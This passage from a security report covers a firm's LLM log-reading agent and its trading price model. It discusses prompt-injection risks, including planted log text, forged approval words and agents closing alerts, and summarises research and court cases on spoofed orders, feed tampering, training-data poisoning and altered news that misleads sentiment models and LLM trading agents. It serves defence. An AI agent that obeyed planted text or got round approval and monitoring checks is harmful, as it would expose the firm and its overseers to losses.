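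Shah and Kathrotia recommend using fixed checks like these wherever possible, because a model that checks another model's work also reads untrusted text and can be misled by it. Even a fixed check can fail if it relies on something the attacker can write. They cite an experiment in which a check on the source of a text relied on labels inside that text. One planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The software that fetches a log record should therefore attach the label, based on where the record came from.

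### Asking a person before a change

Human approval can catch a command that has the right form but makes no sense in the circumstances. Koutidis and colleagues required it for all 41 actions their system proposed, so none ran automatically. The model took 19 to 58 seconds to produce each proposal, and a real engineer would have needed additional time to consider it. That delay is acceptable for a rollback but might be too long for an attack that spreads within seconds, so Larkfield could allow temporary blocks without approval and rely on the policy to limit them.

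Approval becomes less useful as requests multiply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that users who are annoyed by the requests may stop reading them. Larkfield should reserve approval for the few changes that would be hard to reverse or could expose its systems. Each request should show the exact command and evidence from outside the logs. The agent's explanation should come after these, because it may be persuasive but wrong.

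The approval must also be stored where the agent can't write. If the agent looked for the word "approved" in its input, an outsider could put that word in a user name. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping approvals in a separate store and recording how often the agent has used each one. At Larkfield, each approval should cover one exact command, so that planted text can't lead the agent to reuse last week's approval for a different rollback.

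### Keeping alerts that the model cannot suppress

Planted text can't change what a SIEM rule counts, but Larkfield loses this protection if the model can close the resulting alert. The team should therefore choose a set of alerts that always reach a person, such as a successful login after many failures, a change to the table of weights, or a new administrator account. The model can add a summary to these alerts but can't close, delay or downgrade them.

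Human review gives the staff more work. Koutidis and colleagues note that most alerts are false or of little value, and the models in Canale's simulation closed about 90 per cent of the false alarms. If people had to read every alert again, Larkfield would lose much of the LLM's benefit. It could let the model close less serious alerts and have a person review a random sample of them each week. This would show whether the model often makes mistakes, but would probably miss a single successful attack.

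Rules detect only what their writers anticipated. An attacker can also trigger a simple rule thousands of times to bury an important alert, so the software should group repeated alerts without using the model to pick out the important ones. The agent's account must not have permission to edit the rules.

Some of these rules should monitor the agent itself. David C expects that attackers will usually need several attempts to refine their text, and that failed tool calls may reveal the early ones. If the policy rejects a command to block the exchange's address, the attack has failed, but somebody at Larkfield should find out, before the attacker tries again, why the agent proposed it.

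## How manipulated market data misleads a trading model

To mislead Larkfield's price model, an attacker has to change the numbers it reads. A rival trader can do this by placing real orders, and someone who controls the data feed can alter the figures before they reach Larkfield. Some firms' models also read news, which an attacker can invent or alter.

An attacker who places false orders risks having them filled, and placing orders to deceive other traders is illegal in many countries. Tampering with a data feed requires breaking into a supplier or a network connection, but sending false figures puts none of the attacker's money at risk.

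### Placing real orders to mislead

Suppose a trader wants to sell 100 shares for slightly more than buyers are bidding. The trader offers them at the higher price and also places a much larger buy order just below the highest bid. The large order adds apparent demand to the order book, so models that use the book as input may forecast a price rise. If a firm buys the 100 shares because of such a forecast, the trader cancels the large order.

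The effect of the false order depends on how a model condenses the book. One method is the size-weighted average price, in which each price counts in proportion to the number of shares that traders want to buy or sell at it:

size-weighted average = sum of (price × size) / sum of sizes

If traders bid for 1,000 shares at $10.00 and offer 1,000 at $10.02, the average price weighted by shares is (1,000 × 10.00 + 1,000 × 10.02) / 2,000 = $10.01. If somebody offers another 1,000 shares at $10.02, the average becomes (1,000 × 10.00 + 2,000 × 10.02) / 3,000 = $10.0133. It has risen by a third of a cent, although nobody has traded and the best prices have not changed.

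Larkfield's model uses the order imbalance instead, which the same order would reduce from 0 to −0.33. If the price had not changed recently, the forecast would fall from 0 to −0.67 cents and Larkfield would sell. An extra offer to sell therefore raises one measure and lowers the other, so an attacker who guesses wrongly which features a model uses may push its forecast in the wrong direction.

Trading models still commonly use displayed order sizes as an input, as the AFM found among the Dutch firms it studied. The server-based models in *In-Network Market Prediction Using Machine Learning and Limit Order Books* (2026) use the sizes at up to ten price levels. The versions that run inside a network switch, where memory is scarce, use up to three. The switch versions are probably riskier for an attacker to mislead, because the false orders have to be close to the best price, where other traders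 are more likely to accept them.

### What false orders did to models trained on Nasdaq data

The founding study of such attacks is *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021). It used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, and calculated the size-weighted average price every hundredth of a second. Each model took 60 seconds of these averages, or 6,000 numbers, as input and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The three outcomes were about equally common, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

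The attacking program calculated how extra shares at each price and moment would change the model's error, then increased the orders that raised it. It repeated this up to 200 times, and stopped when the forecast became wrong or the orders were worth more than $100,000. It could order only whole shares, at the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices. Each order stayed in the simulated book until a trade took place at its price.

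The researchers attacked a linear model, a plain neural network with four hidden layers, and an LSTM, a type of neural network designed for sequences. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the attack, in per cent.

| Model | Ford | General Electric | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 34.7 → 16.7 | 36.4 → 19.5 | 34.2 → 29.0 |
| Plain neural network | 36.6 → 7.2 | 36.9 → 9.9 | 35.7 → 27.6 |
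| LSTM | 36.4 → 21.8 | 35.7 → 20.6 | 37.1 → 35.6 |

Orders designed to mislead the plain neural network reduced its accuracy on Ford shares by 29 points. These orders were worth about $24,000 on average and made up only 0.4 per cent of the shares on display. Random orders worth more than $2 million reduced its accuracy by just 3 points. A model that copes well with ordinary market noise may therefore still be easy to mislead deliberately.

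Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, so the smallest order was 20 times as expensive. Nvidia also had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume. The attacker could therefore adjust the average only in coarse steps, and rounding to whole shares made most of the calculated orders ineffective.

### Why only a precomputed attack is realistic

Nobody could carry out this attack in a real market, because the program used information about the future. It used the correct forecast to steer the model towards any other answer, and it used data from the end of each 60-second period to choose orders for the beginning. It also used the model's parameters, which a real attacker usually would not have.

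Goldblum and colleagues therefore tested a second attack without these advantages. They trained their own model and used past data to calculate one fixed sequence of orders that would push its forecasts in a chosen direction. The sequence specifies the size of the order at each moment and how far from the best price to place it. An attacker could prepare the sequence in advance and use it on any day against a model whose parameters are secret.

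A sequence of orders for Ford shares, calculated using the plain neural network, fooled that network 36 per cent of the time, the LSTM 40 per cent and the linear model 12 per cent. The orders amounted to 0.8 per cent of the shares on display. These success rates count only cases in which the model's original forecast was correct and differed from the attacker's target. The LSTM was correct only 36 per cent of the time before the attack, so the sequence replaced a correct forecast with the attacker's target in roughly a tenth of all cases. Goldblum and colleagues do not report how often the sequence changed forecasts that were already wrong, which could also have led to trades.

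The LSTM had lost less accuracy than the other Ford models in the first attack. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that its structure hid the information the attacking program needed, without making the model more robust. A firm that had tested only the first attack might have chosen the LSTM as the safest of the three.

The sequence that makes a model forecast a fall consists of sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Goldblum and colleagues describe it both as imitating downward momentum and as creating a temporary extreme from which the model predicts a return to normal. The second explanation fits the arithmetic better, because extra sell orders raise the size-weighted average. The sequence therefore ends with an unusually high average, and a model that has learned that prices drift back towards their usual level will forecast a fall.

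The sequence of orders must also reach the order book in time. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) argue that the book can change completely while an attacker is still placing orders, so the method works only for shares with low trading volume. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues found that Nvidia's lower volume made precise changes harder. Their simulation had no delays, so it can't show whether the attack would be fast enough for a busy share such as Ford.

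### Whether the attacker would make money

Accuracy of 34 to 37 per cent may be enough to trade on, because profitable price models typically beat simple guesses by only a few percentage points, as Goldblum and colleagues point out. Their study is more limited by its models, which they built as test subjects with a single measure of the order book as input. Trading firms keep their real models secret. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, reports that proprietary data and systems make results in this field hard to reproduce.

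The study also measured wrong forecasts rather than any profit for the attacker. It put the average cost of an attack at less than a dollar, because the attacker's trades were about as likely to gain value as to lose it over such a short time. That figure excludes transaction fees. It also assumes that other traders would behave exactly as they did in the recorded data. In reality, some would react to the new orders, which would change the order book again.

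*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) simulated a market in which other traders react. It contained 40 investors and a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. The market maker set its prices partly by the imbalance between buy and sell orders, which an attacker could exploit. The attacker did not know this rule, so it trained its own model on the public order book and used that model to choose small orders.

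The attack reduced the market maker's average profit to 67 per cent of its usual level, but a trader who placed random orders reduced it to 71 per cent. The attacker also lost about 50,000 in the simulation's currency, while the average investor's loss halved from 4,000 to 2,000, so most of the benefit went to bystanders. The attack was fairly crude, since it could add only one unit at each price and did not use its model's information about prices. Miot still regards the result as evidence that such trading can harm other firms, but accepts that a profitable version would need more work.

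An attacker who wants to profit must also avoid having the false order filled. Fabre and Challet (2025) studied this risk in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network on December 2022 orders from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to predict how the price would move in the second after each new order. The prediction depended on the order's size, its distance from the best price, and recent trading. A large order near the best price moved the predicted price most, but was also the most likely to be filled.

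Fabre and Challet considered a trader who places a genuine order worth $100 on one side of the order book and a large false one on the other. If the genuine order does not trade within a second, the trader has to accept a worse price and pay a fee of 0.05 per cent, or 5 cents. If somebody accepts the false order, the trader has to reverse that trade and pay the same rate on it. For a false order of $25,000, the fee alone is $12.50, as much as the trader would save in fees on 250 successful attempts. With a larger genuine order, fewer successes would cover that fee.

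They applied this calculation to 88 million bitcoin orders from four days in December 2024. Of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500, about 31 per cent were large enough and far enough from the best price for spoofing to be profitable on average. None of these was at the best price. After these orders, the price moved by an average of only 0.0015 per cent in the direction that would have helped a spoofer, or 15 cents on a holding of $10,000. After the rest of the 8.6 million orders, the average move was a third of that.

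The 31 per cent figure estimates the opportunity for spoofing, not the share of large orders that were dishonest. Market makers also place large orders at several prices, and Fabre and Challet had no data on who placed each order. The estimate may also be too high because their model describes price changes with a slightly lopsided bell curve. Such a curve understates how often prices jump suddenly in real markets, and a jump would leave a spoofer with an unwanted $25,000 purchase.

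False orders for one asset may also shift a model's forecast for another. In a second model, which read the order books for both bitcoin and ether, large bitcoin orders shifted the forecast for ether more reliably than ether orders shifted the forecast for bitcoin. Fabre and Challet tested only ten moments for each combination of size and distance, so the result is tentative. If it holds for shares, a firm whose model reads several order books would have to watch for false orders in all of them.

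### What spoofing law and prosecutions add

Goldblum and colleagues note that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing illegal in the United States. The Act's explicit ban covers futures and similar contracts, and US authorities use older market manipulation laws against spoofing in shares. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers both.

In 2015, Michael Coscia, a futures trader, became the first person convicted at trial under the Dodd-Frank ban on spoofing. He used software that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. People can't react that quickly, so many of the traders who accepted the small orders were probably using software too. In 2020, JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million to settle US charges that its traders had spoofed the markets for precious metals and government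 bonds.

These cases show that some traders found false orders useful enough to keep placing them, and Coscia's case suggests that automated systems responded. They are weaker evidence that false orders mislead machine-learning models. The offence depends on the trader's intention to cancel, so prosecutors do not need to prove that any particular program made a wrong forecast. A program with a simple fixed rule, such as buying whenever bids outnumber offers, could also have responded the same way.

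The cases that reach court may also be the easiest to detect. Fabre and Challet point out that researchers often use prosecuted cases to build tools for detecting manipulation, and such tools may miss subtler methods. Goldblum and colleagues warn that calculated orders may be harder for regulators to notice than traditional spoofing. In one of their examples, a person could not have told the altered order book from the original. But an exchange knows which member placed each order, so it can still spot a firm that repeatedly places and cancels orders. Surveillance is therefore a serious deterrent on a regulated stock exchange. Fabre and Challet expect more spoofing on cryptocurrency exchanges, where there is less supervision.

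### Tampering with the data feed

An attacker who controls the data feed can mislead a trading model without placing a deceptive order. Nehemya and colleagues considered three such attackers. The first intercepts the data on its way to a single firm. The second is a dishonest broker that alters the data for all its clients. The third has broken into a broker, which then unknowingly passes on false data.

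The researchers used share prices of large US companies, recorded every minute from September 2017 to February 2018. Software condensed each 25 minutes of data into 17 features, such as recent trends and how much the price varied. The researchers trained three neural networks of different designs to predict from these features whether the price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. The networks were right about two-thirds of the time.

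The attacker prepares one set of small price changes in advance. A program takes one batch of past examples at a time and looks for the smallest changes that make the model predict a rise in most of them. It adds these to the changes from earlier batches and scales the total back if it exceeds a set limit. Once the combined changes work on enough past examples, the attacker adds the same changes to new data. Nehemya and colleagues used 120 examples from three trading days in January 2018 to prepare the changes, then tested them on data from the following six weeks.

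| Share price | Average price | Average change | Predicted a rise after tampering (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $1,100 | 26.6 cents | 91.4 |
| Medium | $545 | 15.2 cents | 89.6 |
| Low | $141 | 3.6 cents | 93.9 |

The tampering changed prices by only about 0.02 per cent. The success rates include forecasts that would have predicted a rise anyway, and half of the test examples were real rises. The share of forecasts that changed is a fairer measure, and it was about 40 to 44 per cent. Random changes of the same size altered 16 to 18 per cent of forecasts, in no particular direction. The tampering was least effective in early February 2018, when the market fell sharply and recent prices gave strong evidence against a rise.

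Changes calculated for one network also worked on the others. For IBM and Apple shares, they made a network of a different design predict a rise in 93 to 95 per cent of cases. Nehemya and colleagues think this is because all three networks used the same code to condense the data. If several firms used the same free trading software, a dishonest broker might mislead all of them with one set of changes.

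The researchers tried two defences and gave the defender a large advantage: knowing the exact changes the attacker would make. One simple detector failed to find the tampered data, and another found more of it but raised many false alarms. Retraining the price model on tampered examples reduced the attack's success rate from over 90 to about 70 per cent, but the model's accuracy on genuine data fell from almost 70 to just under 60 per cent. That loss of accuracy would remove much of a firm's profit. Comparing the feed with a second supplier's would be simpler, although small timing differences between suppliers can look like tampering.

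The experiment made the attack easier by using a separate 25-minute period for each test example. In a continuous feed, each minute's figures belong to 25 overlapping periods, so changes aligned with one period will be out of step with the next. An attacker could still target a single forecast at a chosen moment, but would find it harder to control every forecast for an hour. The study did not simulate trades, so it shows how often the forecasts changed but not how much a firm would lose.

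Larkfield's model predicts only a few seconds ahead from the latest order book, so these figures do not apply to it directly. It is easier to mislead because it has only two features, and anyone who controlled the feed could choose an order imbalance that produced the forecast they wanted. If Larkfield stored the false data, the nightly job would also refit the weights on it, and the damage could continue after the attacker lost access.

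### Changing the slope of a forecast

Some firms use models that forecast a series of daily prices. Making such a forecast less accurate does not necessarily help an attacker, who usually wants it to point up or down. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, describes two attacks that control the slope of the forecast. One uses only the first and last predicted prices:

slope = (last price − first price) / number of days between them

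The other uses the line that best fits all the predicted prices. In both, the attacker picks a direction, t, which is 1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, and minimises this penalty:

penalty = c × e^(−t × d × slope)

Here c and d are positive constants that the attacker chooses. For a rise, the penalty shrinks as the slope increases. A program repeatedly nudges each past price in the direction that reduces the penalty, but keeps each price within a set distance of its true value.

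Luszczynski tested the attacks on N-HiTS, a neural network that read 100 days of prices and forecast the next 20. The training data covered 360 large US companies, and the attacks used data from another 72. The first attack doubled the forecasts' average slope, from 3.4 to 6.8 cents a day, when it could change each price by up to 2 per cent of the share's typical price. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, the slope rose to 4.4 cents. A 2 per cent limit was also enough for an attack in the other direction to flatten the average rising forecast.

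The attack that doubled the slope raised the average forecasting error only from $2.15 to $2.26, so a firm that monitored only that error would probably not notice the attack. Luszczynski also trained a neural network to distinguish altered prices from real ones. It was right 52 per cent of the time for one attack and 56 per cent for the other, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Luszczynski tested the attack on only one model, in an undergraduate research project, and the attacker needed full access to that model. Someone with that much access to a firm's systems could often change the model's parameters or forecasts directly. Many sources also publish daily closing prices, so a difference of 2 per cent would be obvious to a firm that compared them. The attack is more plausible against a firm that takes its price history from one supplier and never compares it with another's.

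### False and altered news

Many trading systems read news, though Larkfield's model does not. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes firms whose software reads company announcements and economic figures within milliseconds and turns them into signals to buy or sell. The software usually relies on a sentiment model, which classifies a text as good or bad news for a company's shares.

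A false report can move a market without exploiting any weakness in a model. Nehemya and colleagues cite the 2013 hacking of the Associated Press, when a false report of explosions at the White House briefly cut the value of US shares by about $136 billion. Human traders could have believed the report too, so the episode does not show how much of the fall trading software caused.

Altered news can mislead a model while looking normal to a person. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, changed headlines in two ways. They replaced letters with others that look the same but have different computer codes, and they added text that people can't see. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, report that one method fooled FinBERT, a widely used financial sentiment model, 67 per cent of the time and the other 99 per cent.

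Rizvani and colleagues also found that altering headlines on a single day reduced a trading system's return for the year by 3.67 percentage points on average, and by 17.70 points in the worst case. A fall in returns is better evidence of financial harm than a count of wrong forecasts. The attacker still has to get the altered headline into a feed that the firm reads. A program could also remove hidden text and convert unusual letters to ordinary ones before the model reads the headline.

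Such a program would not help if the attacker changed the words themselves. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes models that predicted share prices from Twitter posts. Researchers misled them by quoting an influential user's post with a word or two altered, which anyone with an account could do. LLM agents that trade on the news have a similar weakness. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), fabricated stories misled an agent in 62 per cent of attempts on average.

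False news can also affect Larkfield indirectly. If an altered headline leads other firms' software to sell, the sell orders appear in the order book within moments, and Larkfield's model treats them as ordinary selling. The orders are real and the feed is accurate, so neither a second data supplier nor a search for cancelled orders would reveal the problem.

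## Protecting a trading model's parameters and limiting its orders

The best-documented case of tampering with trading models comes from Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that manages more than $60 billion. The person accused worked at the firm, which trades for its clients using models that forecast how securities will perform.

Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports that the firm kept these models' code in a secure file called the Jar, which only the engineering team could update. As the models needed more parameters, researchers began to keep some of the parameters in a database called celFS, which they and various other staff could read and edit. The code in the Jar used those parameters, so anyone who could edit them could change a live model without touching its code. Larkfield stores its two weights in much the same way.

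Employees warned senior management about this in early 2019. Several people, including a co-founder, proposed solutions, but they could not agree on one. In January 2022 a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous to allow this". That June, an employee accidentally overwrote several models' parameters. Staff restored them before the market opened, and the firm then gave write access only to certain engineers, who made changes on written request. The firm did not start monitoring the database until August 2023.

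By then, somebody had altered at least 14 live models. The changes affected decorrelation parameters, which stop a new model from repeating what existing models already predict. In a simplified example, an existing model forecasts that a share will rise by 10 cents, and a new model forecasts 12. The firm wants only the new information, so it subtracts the overlap:

contribution of the new model = 12 − 1 × 10 = 2 cents

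With the decorrelation parameter set to 1, the two models together forecast 12 cents. If somebody changes the parameter to 0, the new model contributes 12 cents, the total rises to 22, and the firm buys far more shares than it intended. The new model also appears to add valuable information, although its forecast mostly duplicates the other model's.

### Findings and allegations

The US securities regulator, the SEC (2025), settled its case against Two Sigma in January 2025. The SEC found that employees had recognised the weaknesses in or before March 2019, and that the firm had no written procedures to deal with them and had failed to supervise the employee who made the changes. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to clients who had lost money and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

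The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) names the employee as Jian Wu and alleges that he secretly altered the models between November 2021 and August 2023 while telling the firm that their forecasts were unique. Prosecutors charged him the same day with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. They allege in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that he also tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform and, after the firm found out, made further changes to hide the earlier ones. The alleged motive was pay, which reached about $23 million for 2022. Stempel (2025), in *US charges Two Sigma quant researcher with $165m fraud*, reported that the firm had cancelled $8 million of his performance grants but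 had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses.

Hedgeweek's *Ex-Two Sigma quant charged with model manipulation in $170m fraud case* reports that Wu has denied wrongdoing. In an earlier court petition, his lawyer argued that Two Sigma had no policy covering the changes and blamed its "abysmally weak controls". The SEC's findings partly support this, since they also describe a firm without written procedures, but they do not settle whether he deceived his employer. Prosecutors called Wu a fugitive in September 2025, and West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reported that they were also trying to seize his Manhattan apartment. As of December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of an arrest or trial.

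### Treating parameters as code

Whatever a court decides about Wu, Two Sigma's weakness was that it reviewed changes to its code but not changes to the numbers the code used. For both code and numbers, Larkfield should keep every version, record who changed what, and let nobody put a change into live use alone.

The nightly refit makes this harder, because two people who had to approve new weights every morning would probably stop checking them within a month. Larkfield can instead have people review the refitting program and set the range of weights it may produce. Only that program's account can write to the table. New weights within the range go live automatically, and any others wait for a person to approve them.

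Suppose the imbalance weight must stay between 1.5 and 2.5 and can change by at most 10 per cent a night. The change from 2 to −4 would break both rules. The fixed range is necessary because an attacker who cut the weight by 10 per cent each night could bring it from 2 to below 1 in a week without breaking the nightly rule. In an unusual market, an honest refit may also fall outside the range. Larkfield would then trade on the previous weights, or not at all, until somebody had looked at the refit.

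### A second approver who sees the effect

After the accident in June 2022, Two Sigma required written requests for changes, but the alleged scheme continued for another year. According to the SEC's order, the employee submitted written requests for some of his changes because he knew that nobody would question their substance. The engineers who handled them apparently checked little more than that a request existed.

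This is understandable, because a reader can learn almost nothing from a request to change one number to another. Larkfield's approver should see what the change does. Software can run last week's market data through the old and new versions and show how many forecasts changed direction, how many more shares the firm would have bought, and how closely the new forecasts follow those of any other model. A researcher should not choose the data for this comparison, because Wu allegedly tested his models on misleading data. The approver's bonus should not depend on the model either.

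Shared accounts would defeat all of these controls. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for Q4 2025* describes a case against the trading firm Virtu Americas, in which the SEC alleged that staff could open a database of sensitive customer information with two widely shared usernames and passwords. Virtu settled without admitting or denying the allegations. If Larkfield's researchers shared an account, one person could both request and approve a change, and the records would not show who had done so.

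### Signed versions and checks on the live model

A digital signature lets the trading program detect changes that bypass the approval process. When Larkfield approves a set of weights, software calculates a short fingerprint of them and signs it with a secret key. The trading program has a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. If an intruder with a stolen database password changes a weight, the fingerprint no longer matches the signed one, and the program won't load the weights.

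The secret key has to be stored where neither the researchers nor the database's administrators can read it. The signature should also cover the date and version number, or an intruder could restore old weights with a valid signature. An attacker who takes over the refitting program can still get bad weights signed, which is why the permitted range matters.

Signatures protect the weights only until the trading program loads them. A separate program should therefore query the live model's version every few minutes and compare it with the approved one. It can also send the model a fixed test input through a path that never places orders. With the weights 2 and 0.5, an imbalance of 0.2 and a price change of 0.4 cents must produce a forecast of 0.6. A different result would mean that the weights or the code had changed.

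Two kinds of monitoring seem to have exposed the changes at Two Sigma. Global Trading reports that the firm identified them after it began monitoring the database. Stempel reports that employees noticed higher correlations than they expected between Wu's models and others. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A firm with several models could record the correlation between each pair when it approves them, then raise an alarm if the live figure rises well above the recorded one. Some alarms will be false, because models often agree more than usual when the whole market falls.

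Larkfield has only one price model, so it has nothing to compare it with until it adds a second. The other checks take little effort at a firm with two weights. At a firm with thousands of parameters and dozens of researchers, they would slow down legitimate work, which may be one reason Two Sigma took so long to agree on a solution.

### Tampering with the training data

An attacker who can't edit the weights may still be able to edit the price history used to retrain the model each night. No confirmed case of this at a trading firm seems to be public. The closest is the allegation about Wu's test data, but that data was for evaluating a model, not training it.

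A small calculation shows why the risk is still worth guarding against. Ignore the latest price change and suppose that the job fits only the imbalance weight, by the usual method of least squares:

weight = sum of (imbalance × price change) / sum of (imbalance²)

Suppose there are 1,000 genuine records in which the imbalance is either 0.5 or −0.5 and the price then moves 1 cent in the same direction. The weight is 500 / 250 = 2. If somebody adds ten records with an imbalance of 0.5 and a price fall of 60 cents, the weight becomes (500 − 300) / (250 + 2.5), or about 0.8. Adding 1 per cent more records has cut the weight by more than half, because least squares gives extreme values great influence.

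If the job first limits every price change to 5 cents, the same ten records reduce the weight only to about 1.9, but the job also ignores the true size of rare, large moves. An attacker could switch to adding many small errors, so Larkfield also needs to protect the history itself. It can save each day's data in a store that allows additions but no edits, keep a fingerprint of each file, and require approval for any correction from the supplier. If it later discovers that a day's data was false, it can then rebuild the weights from clean data.

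### Theft of models

Theft of trading code has led to several prosecutions. The largest current case concerns Richard Ho, formerly of Headlands Technologies, a quantitative trading firm that spent more than $1 billion developing its code. The indictment alleges that Ho secretly started his own firm in 2021 and used his employer's code to build its trading system (Investment Executive, *Quant trader accused of stealing code*). In June 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the charge (Bloomberg Law, *Quant Fails to Get $1 Billion Source-Code Theft Charge Tossed*, 2026).

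Ho says he wrote the code himself. *As Quant Prosecuted for Stealing Headlands Code Press Opposed Closure* (Lee, 2026) recounts a hearing at which prosecutors said they had seized 15 terabytes of his firm's files, and his lawyer complained of receiving only 61 snippets of the disputed code. Law360's *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial* reported that he repeated his denial to a jury in New York. No verdict seems to have been published by early December 2026. The dispute shows how hard it can be for a firm to prove theft afterwards, because two trading systems may do similar things for innocent reasons.

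In an earlier case, Yihao Pu, a former employee of the hedge fund Citadel, pleaded guilty in 2014 to possessing its trade secrets. Finextra's *Ex-Citadel staffer charged over code theft* had reported that he was thought to be using stolen "alpha data" to work out how Citadel's algorithms traded currency futures. A firm that guards its code but leaves its stored forecasts unprotected may therefore reveal much of what the code does.

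Encryption gives limited protection against the engineers who run the systems. In 2017 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Zhengquan Zhang in *Computer Engineer Arrested For Theft Of Proprietary Trading Code From His Employer*. Dark Reading's *Computer Engineer Charged with Theft of Proprietary Computer Code* reports that Zhang allegedly installed a program to obtain the encryption keys and took more than three million files over a year. Alarms on bulk copying might catch a theft on that scale, but not somebody memorising Larkfield's two weights, so the firm should assume that any researcher who leaves knows them.

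A stolen model also makes manipulation easier, since a rival can work out which orders would mislead it. Larkfield could change the model's features after a theft, but the forecasts might be worse.

### Checking the market data against a second source

These measures don't help if the model is intact but its forecast is wrong. The remaining protections have to work even when no one knows whether the forecast is right.

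Comparing two data feeds can reveal tampering on one of them. The comparison needs to be exact, since Nehemya and colleagues misled their models by changing prices by about 0.02 per cent. Many exchanges number their messages, so Larkfield can match the numbers and treat any difference in content as a fault. Two unaltered copies of message 48,112, for example, should contain exactly the same price and size, even if one arrives a few milliseconds later. This does not work for feeds that supply one-minute averages, because suppliers may calculate those differently.

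The second feed should come from a different supplier over a different network connection, because otherwise one intruder could alter both. The exchange's confirmations of Larkfield's trades are a free third source. If the feed shows a price of $10.00 and Larkfield's order trades at $9.90, the feed may be wrong.

When the sources disagree, the safest response is to stop opening new positions until someone finds out why. An attacker who can only disrupt one feed could keep Larkfield out of the market this way, but that would usually cost less than trading on false prices. Comparing sources can't detect spoofing or the effects of false news.

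### Limits on what the model can order

Pre-trade limits apply to every order, whatever the forecast. Larkfield might use these:

| Check | Setting | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | 500 shares | An order for 5,000 shares after a decimal error |
| Price | Within 1 per cent of the second feed's latest price | An offer to pay $11 for a $10 share |
| Order rate | 20 orders a second | A program stuck in a loop |
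| Position | 5,000 shares of any one company | A long series of small purchases |
| Daily loss | $20,000 | Any order that adds to a position after a bad day |

The position check has to count orders still waiting to trade. If Larkfield holds 4,000 shares and has open orders to buy another 800, an order for 500 more could take it to 5,300, so the check should reject it. A check that counted only completed trades would allow it, along with any others that arrived before the waiting orders traded. The loss check needs prices from the second feed, because an attacker who altered the first could make a losing position look profitable.

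The limits should block orders outright. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered a sale of $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators, who fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024, found that the trader could dismiss a list of 711 warnings without reading them all.

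When Larkfield's researchers want a higher limit, somebody outside the trading team should have to approve it, and the increase should expire at the end of the day. A separate program on a separate server should enforce the limits, with settings that the order program's account can't edit. Otherwise an intruder who takes over the order program can also remove the limits.

### A stop switch

A stop switch blocks new orders and cancels those that have not yet traded. It should work even if the order program has crashed or is under an attacker's control, so it is best placed at the broker or the exchange. Many brokers and exchanges let a firm cancel all its orders through a separate login, or cancel them automatically if the firm's connection fails.

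The switch does not sell the shares Larkfield already holds. An automatic sale could increase the loss, particularly if false prices caused the stop, so a person should decide what to do with the shares. The engineer on call must be able to use the switch without first asking the head of trading, who may want to wait for prices to recover.

Larkfield's other AI system, the log-reading agent, can restart services, and it could mistake a stopped order program for a service that needs restarting. An outsider might also plant text recommending the restart. The firm should remove the order program from the list of services the agent can restart, and require two people's approval before trading resumes after a stop.

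### What happened at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest share traders in the United States, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In an October 2013 order, the SEC traced the loss to Knight's order router, the program that divided clients' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. There was no attacker, and no forecasting model was at fault.

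Technicians had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting still switched on Power Peg. The function was supposed to send small orders until it had filled a client's order. But in 2005 engineers had moved the code that counted the filled shares and had not retested Power Peg, so it kept sending orders.

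In response to 212 client orders, Knight made about four million trades in 154 companies' shares. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies, and in others it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Together, these positions were more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit on the account that held them. The limit was not connected to any program that could block an order.

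Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. These were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too. Staff had no clear procedure for disconnecting the router from the market.

The Knight case is strong evidence for automatic limits, because a working limit on that account would have stopped the orders almost at once, whatever the cause. It is less informative about price models, because a misled model usually places orders that look normal, whereas Knight's router was visibly out of control within minutes.

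### What the rules require

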